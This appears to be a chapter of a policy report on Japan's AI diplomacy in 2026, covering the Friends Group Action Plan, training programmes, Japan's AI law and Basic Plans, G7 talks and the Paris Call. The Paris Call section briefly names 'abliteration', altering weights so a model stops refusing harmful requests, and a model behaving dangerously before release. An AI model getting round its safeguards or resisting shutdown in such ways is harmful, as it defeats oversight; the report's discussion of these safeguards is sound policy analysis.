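Twelve organisations, most of them companies, lead the work on sharing examples of AI in use. The Friends Group did not plan a central website for these examples, so an official who wants to know how AI could help rural clinics has to search each organisation's own pages. Some of that material promotes the publisher's products. Autodesk, for instance, wrote about giving students and teachers free access to its software.

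The World Bank has a collection closer to what such an official needs, though the Bank is not one of the twelve. Its *Making AI Work for All* (2026) advertises a repository of more than 100 real uses of AI from over 65 countries.

JICA, Microsoft, the APO and the expert centres of the Global Partnership on AI lead the programmes for young people. Microsoft listed training it already offers, including a short qualification on AI and the UN's development goals. The expert centres promised to help students in the Global South set up communities to study AI and its effects on society, but gave no number or date. The APO planned to place top students from a University of Tokyo laboratory with AI companies and public bodies. Those students already have access to some of Japan's best AI teaching, so a country with little AI capacity would benefit mainly if it hosted them or if the APO also chose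 students from the laboratory's overseas courses.

### The World Bank's AI Academy

Under the Action Plan, the World Bank and MIC will hold the Academy's courses in Japan for members of the Friends Group. In its account of the meeting, MIC described the beneficiaries more broadly as "countries of the Global South and others". The difference matters most in Africa, where only four countries belonged to the group in February 2026, so most governments could not send anyone if the Academy admits only members.

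The courses are supposed to cover skills, infrastructure, "small AI" and applications in local languages. The World Bank uses "small AI" to mean practical, affordable tools that work without large or expensive infrastructure. For example, a program could recognise crop diseases from a photo taken on a cheap phone. These topics are a sensible choice, because a country that cannot afford a big data centre can still use such a tool if it works in a language farmers speak.

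Neither the World Bank nor MIC seems to have announced who will pay for the Academy, whether participants will pay fees or when teaching will start. Having to pay for its own flights to Japan could keep a small ministry out. There was no sign of a course by early December, almost nine months after the announcement, but the plan runs until about March 2027, so the Academy is not late yet.

An earlier course gives some idea of what to expect. MIC and the World Bank agreed in April 2023 to jointly train people from developing countries, and held a five-day "Digital Academy" at a Tokyo hotel in December 2024. According to MIC's *Results of the Digital Academy in Collaboration with the World Bank* (2024), those who registered were about 70 officials and company employees from 21 countries in Asia, the Pacific, the Caucasus and Eastern Europe. The World Bank's *Tokyo Digital Academy Program* (2024)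 lists seminars, site visits and case studies on how AI, cloud computing and better networks could help countries withstand climate change and health emergencies.

That is about three people per country. An AI Academy session of the same size would reach roughly a third of the Friends Group's members. Participants might gain useful contacts and a better idea of what to buy, but a week of training in Tokyo cannot make up for a shortage of engineers in their own countries.

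### JICA's online course

JICA wrote in the plan that it had run an online AI programme for the Global South in 2025 and would expand it in 2026. JICA did not name the programme, but it was almost certainly GCI World, an English version of a data science course from the Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory (2026) at the University of Tokyo. The laboratory runs GCI World with JICA. Yutaka Matsuo, who spoke at the Tokyo meeting, heads the laboratory.

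The first session attracted more than 7,000 applicants from 436 universities in 33 countries. About 25,000 students from around 100 countries, most of which are eligible for development aid, started the second session on 8 April 2026. The laboratory also held a lecture and a one-day programming contest in Manila in May, and another event in Dhaka in July. The next session was due to start on 17 September.

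The Japanese foreign ministry's *AI Human Resource Development in Africa* describes the laboratory's African programme, which appears to use the same material, as an introduction to AI through data science. Students learn machine learning and how to process large datasets and visualise data, then apply these skills to business problems such as marketing.

The September session was free, and students, researchers and academic institutions could apply, according to JICA's *Invitation to GCI World 2026 September* (2026). JICA and the laboratory do not seem to have published how they divide the cost. Students do not have to come from a Friends Group country. Zimbabwe was not a member, but JICA's *Tokyo Univ. Matsuo Lab’s visit to ZIM* (2025) reports that more than 200 students at one institute there had enrolled.

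JICA has kept its promise to expand the programme. But 25,000 is the number of people who started the course, and free online courses often lose most of their students before the end. The number who finished, or who later found work using AI, would be a much better measure, but neither JICA nor the laboratory appears to have published it.

Some of these students may also count towards another Japanese pledge, so adding the pledges together could count them twice. In August 2025, Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, announced a plan to train 30,000 people in Africa for work in AI within three years, including 500 "core AI professionals". The same laboratory is a partner in that plan.

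A smaller JICA course outside the Action Plan is probably more relevant to an official who has to write a national AI strategy. JICA's *Digital Policy on the Use of AI and Data for Socio-Economic Development* (2026) describes two weeks of teaching in Japan, from 18 to 31 October, and lists 21 target countries. The list includes Friends Group members Cambodia, Laos, Peru, the Philippines and Viet Nam. None of the eight African countries on it belonged to the group in February.

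JICA also promised to support joint research between people with AI skills and local industries. JICA's *Announcements* records at least one related step, an agreement in June 2026 on a project to develop AI talent in Indonesia.

### The UNDP's much larger figures

The UNDP, the UN's development agency, gave the largest figures in the Action Plan. It said it would help more than 20 countries with AI readiness and strategy in 2026, and support 14 governments in expanding African infrastructure through access to computing power and technical training. It also planned to "mobilise" $10 billion, aiming to create 40 million jobs and $1 trillion in economic growth by 2035.

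These are the UNDP's targets for its own work. The promise runs to 2035, so it cannot be a product of a one-year plan without a budget. The UNDP did not define "mobilised" in its entry. Development agencies commonly use the word for loans and private investment they help arrange, as well as their own spending, so the figure should not be read as $10 billion in grants.

The jobs target is even harder to interpret. Ten billion dollars divided by 40 million jobs is $250 a job, and each dollar would have to produce $100 of growth. The money could pay for only a tiny part of that, so the UNDP presumably expects it to lead others to spend much more. But the UNDP did not state how it would separate the jobs that result from ones that would have existed anyway. The number of countries it helps is easier to check, although "help" could mean anything from a short assessment to a finished national strategy.

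### What Cambodia asked for and received

Cambodia, whose minister gave a keynote speech in Tokyo, has sought Japan's help with infrastructure, security, training and AI in its own language. It does not appear to have published a list of requests, so the clearest evidence of what it wanted is its agreements with Japan and the talks between Chea Vandeth and Yoshimasa Hayashi. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications said the talks covered all four subjects.

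The two ministers had agreed in January to work together on a large language model for Khmer, Cambodia's official language. After a meeting with Southeast Asian ministers that month, Hayashi said many countries wanted AI that reflected their languages and cultures, and a way to avoid "excessive reliance on foreign systems". Tuoi Tre News' *Japan backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI initiative* (2026), a commentary by Akio Yaita of Jiji Press, contrasts this "made-to-order" approach with the ready-made systems that American and Chinese companies sell.

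Most of the other help came through ordinary development aid. In September 2025, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published five areas of support for Cambodia's digital economy. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications reported in January 2026 that it was carrying out five projects under a joint initiative with Japan, and these are probably the same five.

| Need | What Japan offered or agreed | Known position |
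|---|---|---|
| AI in Khmer | Joint work on a language model | Memorandum signed in January 2026; progress since then unclear |
| Computing | Grant for a national data centre's equipment | Cambodia was setting up the centre in May 2026; Japan's share unclear |
| Security | Equipment, experts and training | Probably one of the five projects under way |
| Digital education | Equipment for a public works and transport university | Under way in January 2026 |
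| Policy skills | JICA's October course | Cambodia on the target list; attendance unclear |

Japan planned nearly all of this before the Friends Group met in March. Chea was able to discuss the work with Hayashi at the meeting, but Cambodia would probably have received the same help without it. By December, the Action Plan had brought Cambodia few identifiable benefits beyond the Bangkok workshop for Southeast Asian officials and places on an online course that was also open to non-members.

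Cambodia has also looked to partners other than Japan. In May, Chea described the country's plans for an AI strategy and a research centre at a ministerial meeting between Southeast Asia and the United States in Singapore. Executives from Amazon, Google and Nvidia attended the wider event, according to AKP's *Minister Shares Cambodia’s Digital Advancements at ATxSG 2026* (2026).

### The India–Japan statement of 2 July 2026

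India and Japan backed the Action Plan in a joint statement on AI at their annual summit on 2 July, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. The two prime ministers promised to deepen cooperation within the Friends Group, bring in more of the Global South and "promote the implementation" of the plan. This is useful support from a large developing country that leads none of the plan's projects. But India did not take on a project in the statement, and neither government offered money for one.

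The more concrete parts concern India and Japan themselves. The two countries want to bring 500 skilled Indian AI professionals to Japan by 2030. Research institutes in both countries agreed to develop language models together, and two companies, India's Sarvam and Japan's Preferred Networks, agreed to work together on AI technology more widely. The Week (2026) cites reports that Japan would give India access to a government-run supercomputer, while India would help with Japan's shortage of software engineers.

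For other countries, the leaders promised only to work with partners on training, technical assistance and the reuse of successful AI projects. Their statement set no target, named no recipient and included nothing that a government could apply for.

### The Quad's $85 million for the Indo-Pacific

On 31 October, the foreign ministers of Australia, India, Japan and the United States announced plans to provide more than $85 million to widen access to trusted AI in the Indo-Pacific. The four countries, known as the Quad, cooperate on security and technology. Jiji Press reported the pledge on 1 November in *Japan, 3 Others Pledge 85 M. Dlrs for Indo-Pacific AI Access* (2026).

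All four countries belong to the Friends Group, but their foreign ministers made the pledge separately from the group, more than seven months after the Tokyo meeting. The pledge is not in the Action Plan, and press reports of the announcement do not mention the Hiroshima Process.

According to *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans* (Jha, 2026), the money would pay for technical and financial assistance, partly through a "Quad SI Accelerator". "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the American government's name for AI in general. The ministers did not say how much each country would give or how they would distribute the money.

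The ministers also agreed to look for weak points in the supply of chips and AI hardware, and to choose priority countries for cooperation on mobile networks. They criticised economic coercion, apparently with China in mind, although US Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that the Quad was directed against anyone. The pledge is therefore partly an attempt to influence whose technology the region uses.

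### Development aid or help for Japanese suppliers

Japan's ministries are open about the commercial purpose of much of their support. MIC wrote that it had Japanese companies' expansion abroad in mind when it drew up its 2026 digital work plan with Southeast Asia. Its annual white paper, *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026), describes a strategy that runs from research to winning markets overseas. In a commentary, Yaita makes the same case more bluntly, writing that Japan "needs to move quickly to tap demand in ASEAN" as American and Chinese companies invest there.

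The programmes often bring recipients into contact with Japanese business. Officials on the Foreign Ministry's study visit in March attended four sessions at which start-ups presented their products, according to the ministry's schedule. Nippon Koei, one of the companies Chea met on his trip, is drawing up the master plan for a Cambodian digital park, according to *Minister Chea Vandeth Conducted a Visit to the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency* (2026), from Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications. Another scheme trains Cambodians for digital jobs in Japan, as reported in AKP's *Cambodia, JCA Discuss Digital Skills Cooperation and Investment* (2026). This may benefit the people who get the jobs, but Cambodia could lose some of the engineers it most needs.

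Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes an AI initiative with Southeast Asia under which Japan would also help governments write AI strategies or laws and cooperate more closely through the Friends Group. The Hiroshima texts do not favour Japanese products, but the Japanese companies that report under the OECD's framework would find it easier to work in countries whose rules resemble the Code they already follow.

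The case for calling this aid is strongest for GCI World, because the course is free and its graduates can use what they learn with any company's software. The laboratory hopes the course will "contribute to the development of Japanese industries", but a student in Harare who takes it has no obligation to Japan. Grants for school equipment are also recognisable as aid, even if a Japanese firm supplies the computers.

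Help is just as valuable when it has a commercial motive. Reinecke (2026) reported in *World Bank Economist Seeks Cooperation from Japan on AI* that the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, wants Japan to spread AI technology through trade and investment. Companies that expect a profit may also stay longer than an aid project with a fixed end date. In Fulcrum's *Japan-ASEAN’s vision for “Co-Creating” AI*, Angeline Tan and Kei Koga, two scholars of the region, welcome Japan's approach because they think Japan could be "a more neutral partner" than China or the United States. They call the Khmer project modest and accept that such schemes do not guarantee independence.

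The training looks mainly like aid, while the infrastructure and the work with companies look like both aid and export promotion. The contracts will determine whether Cambodia becomes less dependent on foreign suppliers. It will gain some independence if it owns the Khmer model and its training data, and if its own engineers can run the model on any provider's computers. If only a Japanese company can maintain the system, Cambodia will still depend on a foreign supplier.

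## Japan's AI law, its Basic Plan and its reasons for hosting

Japan has promoted voluntary international rules for AI since 2016, seven years before the Hiroshima summit. Its own AI law also relies on companies' goodwill, although the government now plans to add penalties for providers of the most capable models.

### The eight principles of 2016

At a G7 meeting in Takamatsu, Japan, on 29 April 2016, Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister, proposed international rules for developing AI. It was the first meeting of the G7's communications ministers in 21 years. The Japan Times reported that her eight principles included human control of AI networks and respect for human dignity and privacy.

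Accounts of how the other countries responded differ. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Towards AI Network Society*, a presentation for Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), wrote that Takaichi had proposed a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework" and that the other countries had agreed. The Japan Times reported only general support for further discussion. The newspaper's account is probably more accurate, because AI seems to have been mainly Japan's subject. According to the transcript in MIC's *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), Takaichi said at the closing press conference that the G7 should develop principles with the OECD and the UN's telecoms agency. The British, EU, Italian, American and German representatives who spoke next praised the meeting but did not mention AI.

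MIC set up an expert group, which drafted nine principles in July 2017. The table compares them with the G7's 2023 Code of Conduct.

| Principle in the 2017 draft | Closest part of the 2023 Code |
|---|---|
| Safety | Testing and handling of incidents (actions 1 and 2) |
| Transparency | Public reports on new systems (action 3) |
| Accountability | Published policies for managing risk (action 5) |
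| Security | Protection of models and data (action 6) |
| Collaboration between systems | Technical standards (action 10) |
| Privacy | Protection of personal data (action 11) |
| Ethics, including human dignity | Human rights and bias in the list of risks |
| Controllability | No action of its own |
| Help and choices for users | No action of its own |

Japan's general approach carried over from the 2017 draft to the 2023 Code more fully than the individual principles did. Both texts are non-binding, address developers and allow for revision, and in both cases Japan started in the G7 and then worked with the OECD. The Code is much more specific. For example, the draft asked developers only to "pay attention to" security, while the Code covers access to model weights and insider threats. But human control, one of Takaichi's original eight principles, is less prominent in the Code.

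In her message to the Tokyo meeting, Takaichi presented the Hiroshima Process as a continuation of this work. She described the method fairly but gave little credit to the other governments that negotiated the 2023 texts.

### What the AI law requires

Parliament passed Japan's AI law in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Most of its requirements apply to the government. The prime minister heads an AI strategy headquarters that includes every cabinet minister (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan starts discussions on basic plan for AI use, development*, 2025). The headquarters must draw up a national Basic Plan and guidelines for appropriate use in line with international standards. The government can also investigate harmful uses of AI, such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people).

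The law requires less of companies. The headquarters adopted the guidelines on 19 December 2025, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says they are meant to encourage voluntary efforts. Under the guidelines, companies that develop or provide AI products should draw on international norms and technical standards to make sure their AI is safe and fair. A Japanese company can therefore use the Hiroshima Code to follow the guidelines, but has no legal duty to do so.

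If officials find that a company's image generator makes deepfakes too easily, they can investigate and then give the company guidance and advice. If the company ignores them, the AI law provides no further step, as the news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) notes. The government could still act if the company had broken another law.

A voluntary system like this can work when companies value their relationship with the government, as large Japanese firms usually do. It gives officials less influence over a foreign developer with few staff or contracts in Japan.

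### The Basic Plan of December 2025

The cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, aiming to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The government thought Japan was falling behind in both, and it hoped AI would help with a shrinking population, weak investment and stagnant wages.

An early draft of the Basic Plan set targets of 50% and eventually 80% for the share of people in Japan who had used generative AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct*. The share was then 26.7%, compared with 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China.

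*人工知能基本計画（案）* (2025), the text that the headquarters settled four days before the cabinet's decision, dropped the targets. It has no percentages and refers only to "almost all" citizens trying AI. Nearly a year later, the government was still choosing the plan's indicators, which one of its working groups was due to settle by the end of March 2027.

That month's draft plan sought about 1 trillion yen (then $6.4 billion) of investment from private companies, as Kyodo News' *Japan aims to raise usage of AI to 80%* (2025) also reported. Takaichi separately announced that the government itself would invest over 1 trillion yen in AI, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* (2025). Neither sum is in the text of 19 December.

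Use of generative AI at work also varied by industry. In a July 2025 survey of 96,156 workers, 46.8% of those in information and communications said their workplace used or was testing it. The share was 12.4% in transport and logistics and 8.9% in health and social care, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). The last two industries have severe staff shortages and are where the government most wants AI to help.

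#### The chapter on AI governance

Under the plan's third group of policies, "leading AI governance", the government promised to roughly double the staff of the AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models, and to use Britain's equivalent, with more than 200 staff, as a benchmark. It also promised to keep leading international discussions through the Hiroshima AI Process. MIC would use the Friends Group to strengthen ties with Southeast Asia and other parts of the Global South.

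The chapter contains no target for new members of the group or for company reports to the OECD, so officials could satisfy it by holding meetings, such as the one already planned for March.

### The revision of July 2026

The government released a draft of a second plan on 19 June 2026, less than six months after adopting the first. It had planned yearly updates but moved faster because of advances in AI. Jiji Press's *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) linked the draft to AI-assisted cyberattacks and to models such as Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic. The plan refers to highly capable AI in general and does not appear to name any model.

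The cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July (MLex, *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty*, 2026). The table shows the main changes between the first plan and the Cabinet Office's Japanese text of the second.

| | First plan, December 2025 | Second plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main focus | Getting people to try AI | Rebuilding organisations around AI, including agents |
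| Foreign suppliers | Develop and run some AI independently | "AI sovereignty", without excessive dependence on any country or company |
| Cyberattacks | General promise of suitable measures | A package called Project YATA-Shield |
| AI Safety Institute | Roughly double the staff | Evaluate advanced models for threats to national security |
| AI law | Use the existing powers | Review the law |
| AI summit | Not included | Hold one in Japan soon |

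Under Project YATA-Shield, the government warns operators of power grids and other essential services about AI-assisted attacks and uses advanced AI to look for flaws in its own systems. It introduces new defences in finance first, then extends them to other industries. It also planned to work more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers. Japan needs that cooperation because most of the models it is worried about come from abroad.

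In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026, official English translation), the government admits that the gap between Japan and faster-growing countries in AI use and private investment widened up to 2025. It made its best progress in its own offices, where it reported that 180,000 officials were using Gennai, its generative AI system. In December 2025 it had promised access for more than 100,000. The 180,000 may include officials who have access but rarely use it.

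The second plan gives the Friends Group the new task of considering how governance should change as the technology develops. It does not appear to mention the Action Plan 2026, which the group had announced four months earlier. MIC may have considered the group's projects too detailed for a national plan, but the omission also suggests that they were not a priority for the cabinet.

#### The growth strategy

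A week after approving the second plan, the cabinet adopted an economic policy under which it expects about 370 trillion yen of public and private investment in strategic industries by fiscal 2040, according to News On Japan's *Japan Sets Investment Strategy*. That is about $2.3 trillion (Li, 2026, *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy*).

Headlines about a 370 trillion yen AI strategy are misleading. A footnote in the Basic Plan gives projections to 2040 of 23.1 trillion yen for AI built for particular industries, 10.5 trillion for AI robots and 68 trillion for related semiconductors. These amounts are probably part of the 370 trillion, in which case AI and robots account for about 9% of the total and the semiconductors for another 18%. Much of the money would also have to come from companies, which could change their plans.

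### Plans for penalties

In the autumn, the government began to act on its promise to review the AI law. On 11 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group discussed a first draft of binding duties, and a week later it discussed an outline. The government's AI strategy panel set out a draft bill on 27 November, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

Providers of highly capable AI would have to take measures against its misuse in cyberattacks or in terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They would also have to report to the government. 日本時事新聞 reported that the rules would cover foreign companies and that penalties would apply only to companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order. A company would therefore not be penalized under this law merely because a criminal had misused its model.

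According to *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), the proposed penalties are up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for a business and up to a year in prison for an individual. Such a fine would have little effect on the largest developers. The duty to report and possible on-site inspections would probably matter more, because officials would no longer have to rely on what companies choose to publish.

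The risks in the outline overlap with the first items on the Hiroshima Code's list, so Japan would be making part of a code it promotes as voluntary legally binding at home. But the bill had not reached parliament by early December, and the existing law, which has no penalties, was still in force.

At the same time, Japan is making it easier to use AI. *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026) reported on 5 December that the government wants to review more than 16,000 laws and other rules that may hinder AI use. The two policies are compatible, since a hospital that uses AI to draft notes poses different risks from a company that releases a model capable of hacking. They also suit Japan's economic interests, because looser rules would help Japanese users, while the new duties would fall largely on American and possibly Chinese developers.

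### Why Japan promotes voluntary rules

A country with light rules at home gains if voluntary rules become the international norm. Its companies face fewer binding laws when they sell abroad, and its government is under less pressure to copy stricter countries. By hosting the Friends Group, Japan can encourage governments to choose voluntary rules before they write their own laws.

The government instead argues that AI crosses borders, so domestic rules are not enough, and that Japan's experience since 2016 gives it a responsibility to lead. In her March message, Takaichi said that safe and trustworthy AI "requires us to share principles and knowledge". The Basic Plans add that Japan can specialise in "trustworthy AI" and help other countries build systems that suit their languages and needs.

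There is good evidence that commercial interests matter too, some of it from the government itself. Both Basic Plans include the principle of treating domestic and foreign policy as a single whole. In the first plan, the government wrote that expansion abroad should help limit Japan's "digital deficit", the gap between what the country pays for foreign digital services and what it earns from selling its own. Both plans also support AI exports to the Global South.

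The same preference for voluntary rules probably shaped both Japan's AI law and the Hiroshima Process, so Japan need not have created the Process to protect the law. Takaichi proposed a non-binding framework nine years before the law existed, and the 2017 draft already warned against an "excessive burden on developers". The commercial benefit is also limited, because Japanese companies that sell AI in the EU must obey the AI Act however many countries join the Friends Group.

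Japan's interests may change if parliament passes the penalties. The government would then want foreign developers to give it information and obey its orders, and it could get them to do so more easily if other countries made similar demands. Voluntary rules would still suit small firms and most AI users, but Japan would have more reason to seek firmer agreements on the most advanced models.

Security is becoming another motive. In revised national security documents due by the end of 2026, Japan will declare its aim to become the leading AI nation after the United States and China, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). It also wants to rely less on foreign AI and to develop technology that other countries cannot do without. A reputation for fair leadership in AI diplomacy could help Japan find partners for these goals.

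### The bid for an AI summit

Takaichi also wants Japan to host a full AI summit, which would bring in far more heads of government than the Friends Group can. On 19 December 2025, she told government agencies to work towards holding one as early as possible. In her February message to the Delhi summit, she raised the idea and announced the Tokyo meeting.

The bid became official policy in July 2026, when the government included it in the second Basic Plan. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Takaichi told Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, to start arranging it with other countries without delay. Toshiharu Furukawa had taken over the AI portfolio by October, so the task presumably passed to him.

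Japan does not appear to have announced a date or a city by early December, even after Takaichi spoke at an international meeting on AI in November. The delay may not be Japan's fault, since a host needs other governments to agree on its place in the series. Japan showed in March that it could organise a large international event, but the meeting's low ministerial turnout did less to support its bid.

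## The Paris Call of November 2026 and the G7 talks on frontier AI

In autumn 2026, governments that had spent much of the year discussing how to use AI turned to the security of frontier models. The G7's digital ministers met online to discuss this on 20 October. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary declaration by governments and companies. The declaration cites the Hiroshima Process as one of its foundations. Japan very probably signed it, although early reports left Japan out.

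### From adoption to security

Takaichi mentioned security in one clause of her message to the Tokyo meeting in March. In June, the G7 leaders' lunch on AI in Evian, France, was still titled "ensuring the safe, rapid and efficient adoption of AI", according to the Japanese Prime Minister's Office. In a speech on 10 July that was mostly about investment, Takaichi warned her ministers that criminals could use high-performance AI for cyberattacks.

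On 21 September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems. France was not among them, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted. The UN Security Council met to discuss AI two days later.

One reason for the change was more capable models, which Japan had already cited when it revised its Basic Plan in July. Another, at least in Japan, was a series of cyberattacks that leaked large amounts of company data. When Takaichi met ministers on 26 October, she told them to move quickly to use high-performance AI to look for flaws in the government's own systems, though she did not blame AI for the attacks.

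On 6 November, three days before the Paris meeting, the cabinet set aside about 10 billion yen (roughly $63 million) for urgent cybersecurity measures. Takaichi wanted operators of essential infrastructure to report attacks within hours if possible, and the same day at the latest, so that the government could keep up with attacks "in the age of AI".

A government can encourage AI use largely on its own, but it needs help from abroad when a foreign company's model can find weaknesses in its power grid. Japan and other countries without a leading AI developer therefore had a practical reason to want information from countries that have one.

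### The G7 ministers' meeting of 20 October

France, as the G7's chair, organised the meeting to follow up on a ministerial meeting in May and the Evian summit. All seven countries, the EU and the OECD discussed AI security. Five other countries, including Brazil and India, joined only for a separate discussion on protecting young people online.

The result on AI was a chair's statement. MIC published a provisional Japanese translation, which *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) summarised in detail. A chair's statement is weaker than the joint declaration the same ministers issued in May, because the chair can report what members discussed without getting each of them to agree to every sentence.

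France divided the risks of frontier AI into two groups. The first was cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could make people lose control of a system. The second was deliberate misuse for cyberattacks or for developing chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before release. France also wrote that G7 members needed to coordinate how they share information about risks and incidents.

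The most concrete idea was a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work when something serious happens quickly. The G7 already has four channels that deal with parts of the problem:

- a digital and technology working group
- a working group of national cybersecurity agencies
- a group of cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and other financial supervisors
- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which reports to foreign ministers.

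If a new model could break into banks' payment systems, all four would have a reason to act, and a high-level group could stop them from working separately. The ministers considered creating such a group but did not decide to do so.

Japan's new communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, told the meeting that the Hiroshima Process had to respond quickly to new risks. He offered cooperation on risk assessment and proposed using the Friends Group to spread the G7's values. The group had 70 members by August, up from 66 at the time of the Tokyo meeting, and the Partners' Community had grown from 38 to 52 by October.

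The chair's statement listed the OECD's Reporting Framework among existing work that the G7 could use, along with the OECD's working party on AI governance, international standards bodies and a network of government institutes that measure and evaluate advanced AI. 春夏冬 sees its inclusion as a gain for Japan, which can bring a framework it already helps to run instead of competing for influence over a new institution. That is a fair point about diplomacy, but the gain matters less for security, because unverified reports that companies file about once a year are of little use in an emergency.

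### What the signatories of the Paris Call promised

About 50 people took part in Macron's meeting on 9 November, many of them by video. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The table sets out the main commitments, based on the text in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

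| Subject | Who made the promise | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evaluation | Governments, researchers and developers | To establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks |
| Publication | All signatories | To publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and create a public collection of them |
| Safety standards | All signatories | To ensure strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise |
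| Disclosure | Developers | To disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks |
| Shutdown | Developers | To have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use |
| Incidents | Governments, researchers and developers | To share information, report incidents and give early warnings |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | To offer secure, confidential channels for raising concerns without fear of retaliation |

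The shutdown promise goes further than the Hiroshima Code, which has no action on withdrawing a model. The promise also applies before release, which matters because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, and a model that behaves dangerously could do harm in that time.

The promise has a large gap, though, because developers agreed to shut down only models "within their control". Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy that the company cannot switch off. Some signatories, such as Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, publish weights for some of their models. The developers acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique for altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but promised nothing specific to prevent it. They also wanted to preserve the benefits of open models for research.

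The promise to publish test results could fill a gap in the OECD reports, which seldom include them. If two laboratories used the same test to measure how much their models help with cyberattacks and published the scores, a customer or regulator could see which model was riskier. But the signatories did not say who would run the public collection, what it would have to contain or when it would open. They will also decide for themselves which findings are too sensitive to publish.

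The language on incidents is much softer than the heading suggests. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing information about serious ones. They agreed only to recognise the value of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. The Call sets no deadline for reporting incidents, unlike the EU's code of practice.

The whistleblower promise is clearer, and it covers a subject missing from the Hiroshima Code. An engineer who believes her employer is hiding a dangerous test result should be able to tell the government without losing her job. This requires an office to receive her report and a law to protect her, and the signatories did not say when they would have either.

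#### The example of the pathogen model

If the imaginary company from the chapter on the Code had signed the Paris Call, it would have promised to disclose, as a known risk, that its model could help someone make a pathogen. The Reporting Framework does not require this disclosure. The company would also have needed a way to stop the model, even if only its own staff were using it.

The company would be almost as free as before to decide about release. The signatories set no level of risk at which a developer must use the shutdown mechanism. Outside testing is also conditional, since developers agreed to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices. The company could therefore argue that its usual testing was enough.

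The promise to comply with national standards might constrain the company more, depending on where it operates. In the EU, it would already have to obey the AI Act. In Japan, "strict compliance" would add little unless parliament passes the planned penalties.

### CeSIA's criticism

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit group, criticised the Call as weak. Stanciuc noted in particular that it sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism is correct. No body is responsible for checking whether signatories keep their promises, and a company that breaks one faces no penalty under the Call itself. Even independent oversight would mostly depend on arrangements that governments and companies still have to make.

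Neither Macron nor the companies seem to have replied to CeSIA directly. In a post after the meeting, Macron wrote that he had got commitments from everyone on independent evaluation, sharing alerts and making developers responsible. "Everyone" was an exaggeration, since the American government took part but did not sign.

A better defence is that about 50 people could not have settled risk limits in one meeting, and that the promised common framework is the place to do it. Limits on cyber capabilities, for instance, require agreement on which tests to use and how to account for safeguards. Two AI safety organisations, SaferAI and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, endorsed the Call. CeSIA's objection will be stronger if the signatories have not produced the framework within a year.

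### Whether Japan signed

The two official lists of signatories differ. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list of 10 November has the same six plus Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Both give 9 November as the date of signing.

The lists most likely differ because of timing. Canada's office wrote that the declaration was open to new endorsements and that the list was "being updated". It last changed its page that evening, about ten hours before the Dutch government published the longer list. The Canadian office also seems to have used an earlier draft. Its version calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add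 "verification".

Early press reports used the shorter list of six countries. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* cited the Canadian announcement for it. Stanciuc named the same six on the evening of 10 November, several hours after the Dutch government had published a list of nine. Late signatures had a precedent in Paris. At the February 2025 AI summit there, the French presidency said more countries might sign in the hours after the event, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters.

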